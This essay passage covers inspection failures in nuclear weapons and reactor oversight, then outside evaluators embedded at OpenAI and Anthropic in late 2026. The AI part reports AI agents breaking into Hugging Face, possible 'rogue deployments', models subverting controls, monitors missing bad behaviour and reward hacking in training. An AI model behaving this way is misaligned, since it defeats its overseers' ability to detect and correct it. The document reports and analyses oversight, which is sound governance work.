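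In 2014 Welch led another review, with the retired admiral John Harvey, and they found the opposite problem. Their report (Department of Defense, 2014) describes a force that had come to believe "inspection is the mission". In 2013 the missile wing at Minot went through a total of 32 inspections and exercises to prepare for them. These filled more than 100 days of the year and took 293 days of its commanders' time. A missile maintenance unit at the Bangor submarine base recorded 100 inspections by outside agencies in one year. At some small units in Europe, the people inspecting a function could outnumber those who performed it.

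One airman's mistake could make an entire wing fail its inspection, so commanders directed effort to whatever the inspectors would check. Some of that effort was useful, in the way that a reactor crew gets better at shutdowns by practising them for its examiners. But practising filling in forms improves only a crew's form-filling and leaves less time for the reactor.

No-notice visits, the usual remedy, would have helped less at Minot, where inspections were so frequent that the wing was always preparing for one. Inspectors needed to spend more time watching ordinary work. The Air Force had recently redesigned its general inspections with that aim, but had not extended the change to its nuclear safety inspections, where Welch and Harvey thought it would help most. They also wanted inspectors to report on whether headquarters was helping or hindering the unit, since a wing cannot rehearse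 that.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Officers who controlled land-based nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90 per cent. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that many of them had been cheating.

The Air Force discovered the cheating by accident, when agents investigating drug use found test answers on officers' phones. At the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (March 2014), General Stephen Wilson said that four officers had been at the centre of a ring that shared answers by text message and photograph, and that the cheating might go back to November 2011. According to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*, the investigators thought it might never have come to light without the drug case.

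By March the Air Force had implicated 100 officers at a base with roughly 200 missile officers. Investigators reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that, of the 79 officers, 71 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without success, and five had known and said nothing.

Wilson said that none of the officers needed the answers to pass. Commanders expected 100 per cent, and in some cases used the scores alone to decide whom to promote. An officer with a 97 per cent chance of answering any question correctly will pass a 30-question test about 99 per cent of the time, but will get a perfect score only 40 per cent of the time, and three perfect scores in a month about 6 per cent. A competent officer who answered honestly would therefore fall behind colleagues who cheated. Commanders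 who saw mostly perfect scores also couldn't tell what their crews had forgotten.

The commanders had not known about the ring, but the investigators concluded that leaders had pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" ways of helping those who might fall short, according to the Observer-Reporter. The Air Force removed nine of the wing's leaders, and the wing commander resigned.

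In January, when investigators had implicated only 34 officers, the head of US Strategic Command ordered the whole missile force to take the test again. Of the 472 officers who did, 95.6 per cent passed, which a spokeswoman called normal (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*). The pass rate supports Wilson's claim that the crews knew enough to pass, but it is weak evidence of how far the cheating had spread, because officers who cheat to turn 95 into 100 would still pass without cheating. Wilson said the evidence did not lead to other bases, but investigators at those bases had mostly asked people whether they knew of any cheating, and had searched phones only where they had a lead.

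Experienced sailors serving as instructors at the Navy's reactor training unit in Charleston, South Carolina, had also cheated, on an exam for an advanced qualification they needed for promotion to chief petty officer. The independent reports and demanding standards of the programme Rickover had built did not prevent the cheating. Sailors elsewhere in the nuclear fleet told Welch and Harvey that examiners added obscure questions because outside organisations would call a test too easy if too many people passed. If examiners adjust a test until a fixed share fails, the pass rate stays the same whether sailors know more or less than before.

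People have less reason to falsify results when an honest result does them less harm. The Air Force stopped recording scores and marked tests only as passed or failed. It then replaced the monthly tests with an extra session in a launch-centre simulator, where crews could make mistakes without being taken off duty. Lowther (2015), in *A year later*, called this a new training culture. Wilson also planned formal evaluations every 17 months, in which examiners would watch crews in the simulator and on duty. Separating practice from evaluation lets officers reveal a weakness in training without being penalised for it in their evaluation. Without the evaluations, nobody would check that crews were fit for duty.

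Lowther, who had served on the investigating team, revisited the three missile bases after a year and reported that 98 per cent of the recommendations from the force's own improvement programme were complete or under way. That figure does not measure whether the changes worked. The Pentagon had divided the recommendations of its 2014 reviews into 247 actions and tracked them, but GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) found that the Pentagon could not judge whether those concerning the nuclear security forces had worked. It had relied on surveys of unit morale, which suffered from missing data, data-entry errors and low response rates. GAO's finding does not cover the missile crews' tests, for which the evidence of lasting change still comes mostly from Lowther's interviews.

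### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

Commanders in the nuclear force also collected paperwork to protect themselves. The Pentagon had dropped most of the record-keeping requirements from a programme that checks whether people are fit to work with nuclear weapons, but Welch and Harvey found no commander who had told staff to stop keeping the records. Most admitted that the extra records were a defence against inspectors and did not make them more confident in their people.

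Auditors can check records faster than equipment. Lochbaum (1998), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, studied more than 200 problems reported at ten American nuclear plants over about a year. Workers, government inspectors and equipment breakdowns had revealed them, and the plants' own quality auditors had found none. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, and he counted only problems that reached public reports. The auditors may therefore have found smaller ones, but his complaint was that they found small problems and missed serious ones.

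Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that was not in his study, became the industry's best-known example four years later. Its reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which can corrode through ordinary steel if it leaks and dries out. The lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, was made of ordinary steel more than six inches thick, with a thin stainless lining underneath. Sixty-nine tubes, or nozzles, passed through the head to carry the control rods.

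In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity beside it about the size of a football, where leaking acid had dissolved the steel down to the lining. The lining, about three-eighths of an inch of stainless steel, was holding back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which it was not designed to do. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole, and the plant would have depended on its emergency pumps. The company's investigators estimated that the corrosion had lasted at least four years.

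Staff had seen many signs. During a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, they found rust-coloured deposits on the head, washed off what they could in the time allowed and put the head back with some still in place. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of a radiation monitor so quickly that staff changed them every day or two, though they normally lasted weeks. Managers had repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings in the structure above the head, which would have let people see its surface. The plant inspected the head at each refuelling, but the deposits hid the metal, so the inspections covered almost none of the area that mattered.

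The NRC's resident inspectors knew about the filters and the boric acid collecting on the air coolers, but did not connect these with the head. The agency at the time rated Davis-Besse in its best category. INPO, the industry's peer-review body, had also visited without recognising the danger. Each group saw some of the evidence, and all three had reason to think the plant was performing well.

The NRC nearly forced an inspection that could have found the cavity earlier. In 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina discovered cracks running around nozzles, which could cause a nozzle to break off. That August the NRC asked operators about their own nozzles and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring, arguing that earlier inspections had shown the head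 to be sound. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency had in effect demanded proof of danger before it would act. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the conclusion, and the staff had argued on technical grounds that a few weeks' delay added little risk. But their argument relied partly on the company's account of its own inspections. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about those inspections, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted a manager and an engineer.

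The delay attracted most of the criticism, but it lasted only 47 days, about 3 per cent of the time the head had been corroding. Inspectors could have found the damage nearly two years earlier by looking at the bare metal in 2000.

Davis-Besse stayed closed until March 2004. In 2003 the NRC ordered operators to inspect the heads of such reactors regularly, either by looking at the bare metal or by testing the nozzles with methods such as ultrasound, depending on the plant's risk. The rule proved useful at Davis-Besse in 2010, when technicians found flaws in 24 of the 69 nozzles on the replacement head FirstEnergy had fitted. These nozzles were made of the same alloy as the originals. The plant repaired them before the steel had suffered anything like the earlier damage.

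The NRC also began to assess how staff at troubled plants think about safety. Under NRC guidance from April 2025, inspectors observe daily work and choose at random which employees to question in groups. They promise to avoid attributing answers to individuals as far as possible. They might count how often supervisors mention deadlines and how often they mention safety. Such an assessment might have helped at Davis-Besse, where people knew about the deposits but treated them as a cleaning problem. But the full assessment is for plants already in serious trouble, and Davis-Besse had excellent ratings in 2001.

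### Expecting someone else to look

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that adding people to check a hazard can reduce safety. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons. Extra parts can create new ways for a whole system to fail. Managers who feel better protected may take greater risks, such as running a plant harder. And people who know others are also responsible may do less themselves, as the crews at Minot did when everyone assumed somebody else had checked the missiles.

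How much this matters depends on how good the second check is. Suppose a fitter leaves a valve shut after 2 per cent of jobs, and a checker catches 90 per cent of these errors. The valve then stays shut after 0.2 per cent of jobs. If the fitter grows careless and makes twice as many errors, while the checker starts to trust him and catches only 60 per cent, the figure rises to 1.6 per cent. That is eight times what the plant was counting on, although still slightly better than the 2 per cent expected from a careful fitter with no checker.

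If the checker catches a share c of the errors, he makes things worse only when the fitter's error rate grows by more than a factor of:

1 / (1 − c)

If a checker catches 90 per cent of faults, the fitter would have to become more than ten times as careless before more faults got through than with no checker. If the checker catches 30 per cent, a 43 per cent increase in carelessness would be enough. The danger Sagan describes is therefore greatest where people put a lot of trust in a weak check, as the NRC did in FirstEnergy's inspections.

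*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) reports on nurses observed giving medicines at an Australian children's hospital. Where the rules required two nurses to check a dose, they nearly always did. But the second nurse almost never checked independently, because she already knew the first nurse's answer. Among these doses, the researchers found no sign that double-checking reduced errors.

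The remedy is to keep the checks independent. A second inspector should measure the valve before seeing what the first one wrote. The NRC's guidance on safety culture requires at least two assessors to gather information separately from each part of the plant. The agency also limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one site. A newcomer is less likely to take a colleague's word that a clogged filter is normal, but also doesn't know how often the filter used to clog. An agency with two inspectors at a plant can stagger their moves so that one of them always knows the plant's history.

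### Watching ordinary flights

Airlines have long examined pilots on check flights. Pilots who fail can lose their licence to fly for the company, so they follow procedures carefully on those flights. In the 1990s Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, and his colleagues worked with airlines on a way to find out what crews did the rest of the time. They called it the line operations safety audit (LOSA), because airlines call their scheduled flights line operations.

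A trained observer, often a pilot from the same airline, sits in the spare cockpit seat on a normal flight. The crew can refuse. The observer records on a form the difficulties the crew faces, such as bad weather or a late change of runway, the errors they make, and whether they notice and correct them. The observer leaves the pilots' names off the form, and the airline agrees with the pilots' union not to use it for discipline. Afterwards, representatives of the airline and its pilots review the forms together and remove anything that wasn't an error under the company's rules. The airline then chooses a few problems to work on and tells its pilots the results of the audit.

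In *On error management* (2000), Helmreich reported results from three airlines. Crews made at least one error on 68 per cent of flights. About 85 per cent of the errors had no consequences, and the rest led to a further error or put the aircraft in a less safe position. How often an error mattered depended very much on its kind:

| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Share with consequences |
|---|---|---|
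| Deliberately breaking a rule | 54% | 2% |
| Slip in following a procedure | 29% | 23% |
| Poor decision | 6% | 43% |
| Miscommunication | 6% | 11% |
| Lack of skill or knowledge | 5% | 69% |

Errors from lack of skill were about a tenth as common as deliberate violations, but roughly three times as many of them had consequences. An inspector who only counted broken rules would have concentrated on the least harmful kind of error. However, Helmreich's group also found that crews who broke rules were more likely to make other errors. A violation that does no harm 98 times in 100 is also likely to spread, because nothing happens to discourage it.

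In more than half of the recorded errors, pilots broke a rule in front of an observer. This suggests that many pilots trusted the promise of confidentiality, though some may have broken certain rules for so long that they no longer noticed. Either way, the airline learned something that check flights were unlikely to reveal. If most crews break the same rule, the airline also has to consider whether the rule is bad.

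Continental Airlines ran a full audit in 1996, trained its pilots to catch and correct errors, and repeated the audit in 2000. Crews used checklists better in the second audit. The airline also reported that unstable approaches, in which an aircraft is still too high or too fast close to the runway, had fallen by more than half. These results are encouraging, but Continental had no comparison group, and other changes between the audits could have contributed. Pilots who had just been trained in what the observers would look for may also have flown more carefully while being watched.

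LOSA is well suited to finding drift because it looks at everyday work. It is much less useful for finding hidden failures. An observer can see a crew skip a checklist, but not that an emergency valve has seized, unless the crew needs it on that flight. Airlines therefore still test their equipment and examine their pilots. Those examinations also make the observers' confidentiality easier to defend, because they give the airline another way to remove a pilot who can't fly safely.

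### Deming's objection

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers from 1950, thought factories relied far too much on inspectors. The third of his fourteen points for managers was to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". By the time an inspector rejects a part, the factory has already paid to make it, and inspectors miss some of the bad ones. Futurium's *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post by a developer promoting his own product, extends the argument to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software compensated for a design decision about where to put the engines.

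Deming shared Sagan's worry and saw the problem in factories that checked everything twice. In *Out of the Crisis* (1982), he wrote that each inspector relied on the other, so nobody was responsible. He also told managers to drive out fear, because frightened employees hide problems and report the figures their bosses want. That advice also applied to the commanders at Malmstrom.

Deming's objection is strongest where the fault lies in how an organisation designs or makes something. More testing could not have made Thresher's pipe joints sound. At most, it could have shown the Portsmouth yard that it needed to braze them better. Deming himself used measurements heavily for that purpose. He wanted factories to take samples during the work and use them to improve the process, instead of sorting good parts from bad at the end.

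The objection is weaker for controls that decay in service. Even a well-made latch will rust, and a well-built emergency pump can seize after ten years. Better design can lower the failure rate λ but cannot reduce it to zero, so somebody still has to test the control.

Deming's own rule for when to inspect supports this. If checking one item costs k₁, and letting a faulty one through costs k₂, a factory should check every item when the share that is faulty, p, is greater than:

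k₁ / k₂

If p is smaller, it should check none. Suppose a visit to test a fire door costs 50, and a failed latch carries a one-in-200 chance of an extra 2 million in fire damage over the next year. Then k₂ is 10,000, and yearly testing pays if more than 0.5 per cent of latches have failed by the time of the visit. With λ at 0.1 a year, about 9.5 per cent have. The visit would still be worth the money if the latch were ten times more reliable.

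## Outside evaluators at AI developers at the end of 2026

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable AI models, also rely on safety controls that can fail without anyone noticing. For example, they test whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and they use software to check whether models used inside the company disobey instructions. Outsiders can try a finished model but cannot see most of these controls, so they have had to rely largely on the companies' own reports.

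In the second half of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to admit *embedded evaluators*. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI developer with access to its internal systems or staff. The companies negotiated the terms privately with the evaluators.

### Outside testing before the pledges

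OpenAI has worked with outside testers since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the testers' contracts. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish their work, so OpenAI could block an unfavourable report. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, though some refused, and payment never depended on the results.

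METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw *chains of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them robust against serious countermeasures.

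None of the four companies could veto the report, but each could leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. METR mentioned redactions only where it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admitted that its work depended on good relations with the companies, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR had other funding, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But only the companies could give it access again, so an evaluator can depend on a company without taking a fee.

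After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site and ended up with six. Because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

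### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

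In October METR said that evaluators with such access should ideally be able to use the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the code that trains the models. METR also wanted private interviews with staff, quick publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Disagreements over publication are difficult to resolve because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, competitors would value a new training method that makes a model much more capable, but an evaluator may need to describe it to explain why the risk has grown. A person familiar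 with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's post *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

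Anthropic is cautious about sharing architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

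According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on *alignment* risk, the risk that a model will not do what its developers intend. This helps evaluators learn things they did not know to ask about.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

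These terms apply only to METR, the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish its findings. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

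Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

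One of Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator is financial independence from the company it evaluates. Accenture as a whole could probably meet that condition. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. Faculty is much smaller and could come to rely on the contract. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened those customers could cost it more than the evaluation fee.

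Anthropic compares its programme to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which has no regulator to back it if Anthropic decides to end the arrangement.

### OpenAI's evaluators

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each of which has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. The plans as of November were:

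| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Undesired behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of monitoring software | Samples of the model, its work and its monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
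| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI has not released |
| Goodfire | Studying the inside of models to find and correct faults during training | "Deep access", without published details | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

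In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. A model can learn to earn the reward in ways the developer did not intend, such as cheating on the test. METR can choose what to investigate, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was less extensive than METR had proposed.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine four claims about OpenAI's models. The claims, listed in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), concern whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning. They cover both the models' conduct and the control meant to detect it. A monitoring system may raise no alarms because the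 model behaves well or because the system misses bad behaviour, so Apollo needs to test the system as well as read its log.

OpenAI chose the four organisations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, explains that OpenAI must also approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and desks. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

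Goodfire is the hardest to regard as an independent inspector. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks its work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Helping a developer find faults is useful, but a company that might be sold has a reason to keep a possible buyer happy.

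Apollo's and Transluce's terms both limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

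Transluce will test at least one unreleased OpenAI model but cannot publish those results. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about the models that only OpenAI's staff can use, for which outsiders have the fewest other ways to discover a problem. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee.

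The committee matters because no evaluator at either company has announced any power to stop a training run or delay a release. OpenAI has said since 2024 that the committee can delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns. Transluce can therefore reach people who can delay a release, but they have to choose to do so.

### The argument over access

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators because employees "tell you what you're missing".

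Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could choose whom some assessors spoke to and impose different terms on each organisation. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so readers have reason to check the magazine's account. But Transluce confirms the main complaint and describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, said OpenAI was giving the assessors deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to staff who were not on the approved list, and that it had a process for confirming things they learned informally.

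Anthropic also had no standards to follow when it gave METR broader access a month earlier, which weakens the lack of standards as a defence. But OpenAI's approach has some advantages. Four organisations with different methods may find faults that one would miss, and a specific task makes it easier to tell what an assessor has covered. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. Altman has not yet met his pledge. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the programme and called the assessors credible, reached the same conclusion. He noted that OpenAI's post mentioned its commitments under a White House agreement but not the pledge.

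The list of approved staff is the most serious restriction, because hidden failures may be known only to people doing the work. At Davis-Besse, the workers who kept changing clogged filters had evidence of the leak that the plant's safety ratings did not reflect. Managers drawing up a list will tend to include the people they expect to be relevant. If an OpenAI engineer has noticed that a monitor often stops recording, Apollo may never learn that it should ask to speak to her.

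### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with its assessors, it fired three employees who worked on safety. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes a company spokesperson as saying the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He feared OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed this description and said it remained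 committed to embedding outside assessors.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone who gives an evaluator a useful document may also break a confidentiality rule, and a company must be able to enforce such rules. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the three broke a rule, or whether it would have punished the same conduct if they had shared the information with someone else.

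Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say nothing. Apollo's rule that it must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee makes contact may discourage them further, because they can't be sure of speaking in confidence. A clear written rule about what staff may tell assessors would protect people who followed it and let OpenAI discipline those who did not without seeming to punish candour.

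### How much evaluators can publish

An evaluator can have the right to publish its conclusions but be unable to show the evidence for them. METR's recent work at Anthropic includes examples of both.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but changed none of their conclusions. But the review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it contained less that Anthropic might have wanted to hide.

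METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went much deeper, examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

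METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know the conclusion and how much evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

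Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster, increasing the risks METR worried about. The argument is reasonable, since other developers could use the evidence as instructions. It also serves Anthropic's interests, and nobody outside the company and METR can tell how much of the hidden evidence would have helped a competitor. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could check METR's reading without making anything public.

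McCandlish said that this study was separate from the embedded programme, which has narrower grounds for redaction. The narrower grounds may make little difference, because Anthropic counts information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive.

METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outside opinion is valuable on this kind of question because a developer has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as falling below its own threshold, much as NASA's managers judged each burnt O-ring acceptable.

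### What governments require

The two companies' programmes are based mostly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. They also promised internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, and each company can choose its own auditor.

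California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. As passed, the Act lets companies decide whether to have an audit. It protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so an employee who took the same concern to METR or Apollo might not have the same protection.

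Another Californian proposal, Assembly Bill 1405, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. A register could help exclude dishonest auditors, but it would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on the list.

Illinois will go further by requiring annual audits from 2028. A fixed date makes the audits harder to postpone, but the models may change a great deal before the first one. On the benchmark METR used, Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. If that continued, they would improve as much between METR's November 2026 report and the start of 2028 as they would have in more than two years at the earlier rate. A year would also be a long time between audits of controls that protect against such fast-changing systems.

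Anthropic has shared with Congress a draft bill that would override some of these state rules and add federal requirements. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

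These powers let a public authority, rather than the developer, choose the evaluator and act on the findings. However, the Commission has to decide to use the powers, and they mainly concern models sold in Europe. They are less suited to models that a developer is still training or uses only internally, where embedded evaluators could be most useful.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents had shown a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that no evaluator has seen, but like an accident investigation, it begins after something has gone wrong.

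### Proposals for stronger audits

An "audit" of an AI developer can mean a week spent reading documents or a year spent checking the company's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, runs a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely partly on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they need more access and time, and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, auditing is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced models, and level 2 as a near-term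 goal for the leading few.

By this scale, Transluce's six-week pilot would probably rank near the bottom, because OpenAI chooses which tests Transluce sees. METR's team at Anthropic has broader access and might justify more confidence. But the team uses Anthropic's computers and records, so it could not reliably detect a determined attempt to mislead it. Even a modest audit would be useful if the company is honest but mistaken about its own controls, as NASA was about its backup O-rings.

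An outside team also leaves when its contract ends. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that developers should have permanent auditors of their own. These auditors would form the third of the three lines described earlier and report to the board of directors. They would check whether the company's risk management works, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and be a contact for whistleblowers.

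Internal auditors could see trade secrets without disputes over publication. They could also check in June whether a fault Transluce found in December had returned. At OpenAI, a way to reach the board without going through managers might have given worried employees a safer option than contacting outsiders.

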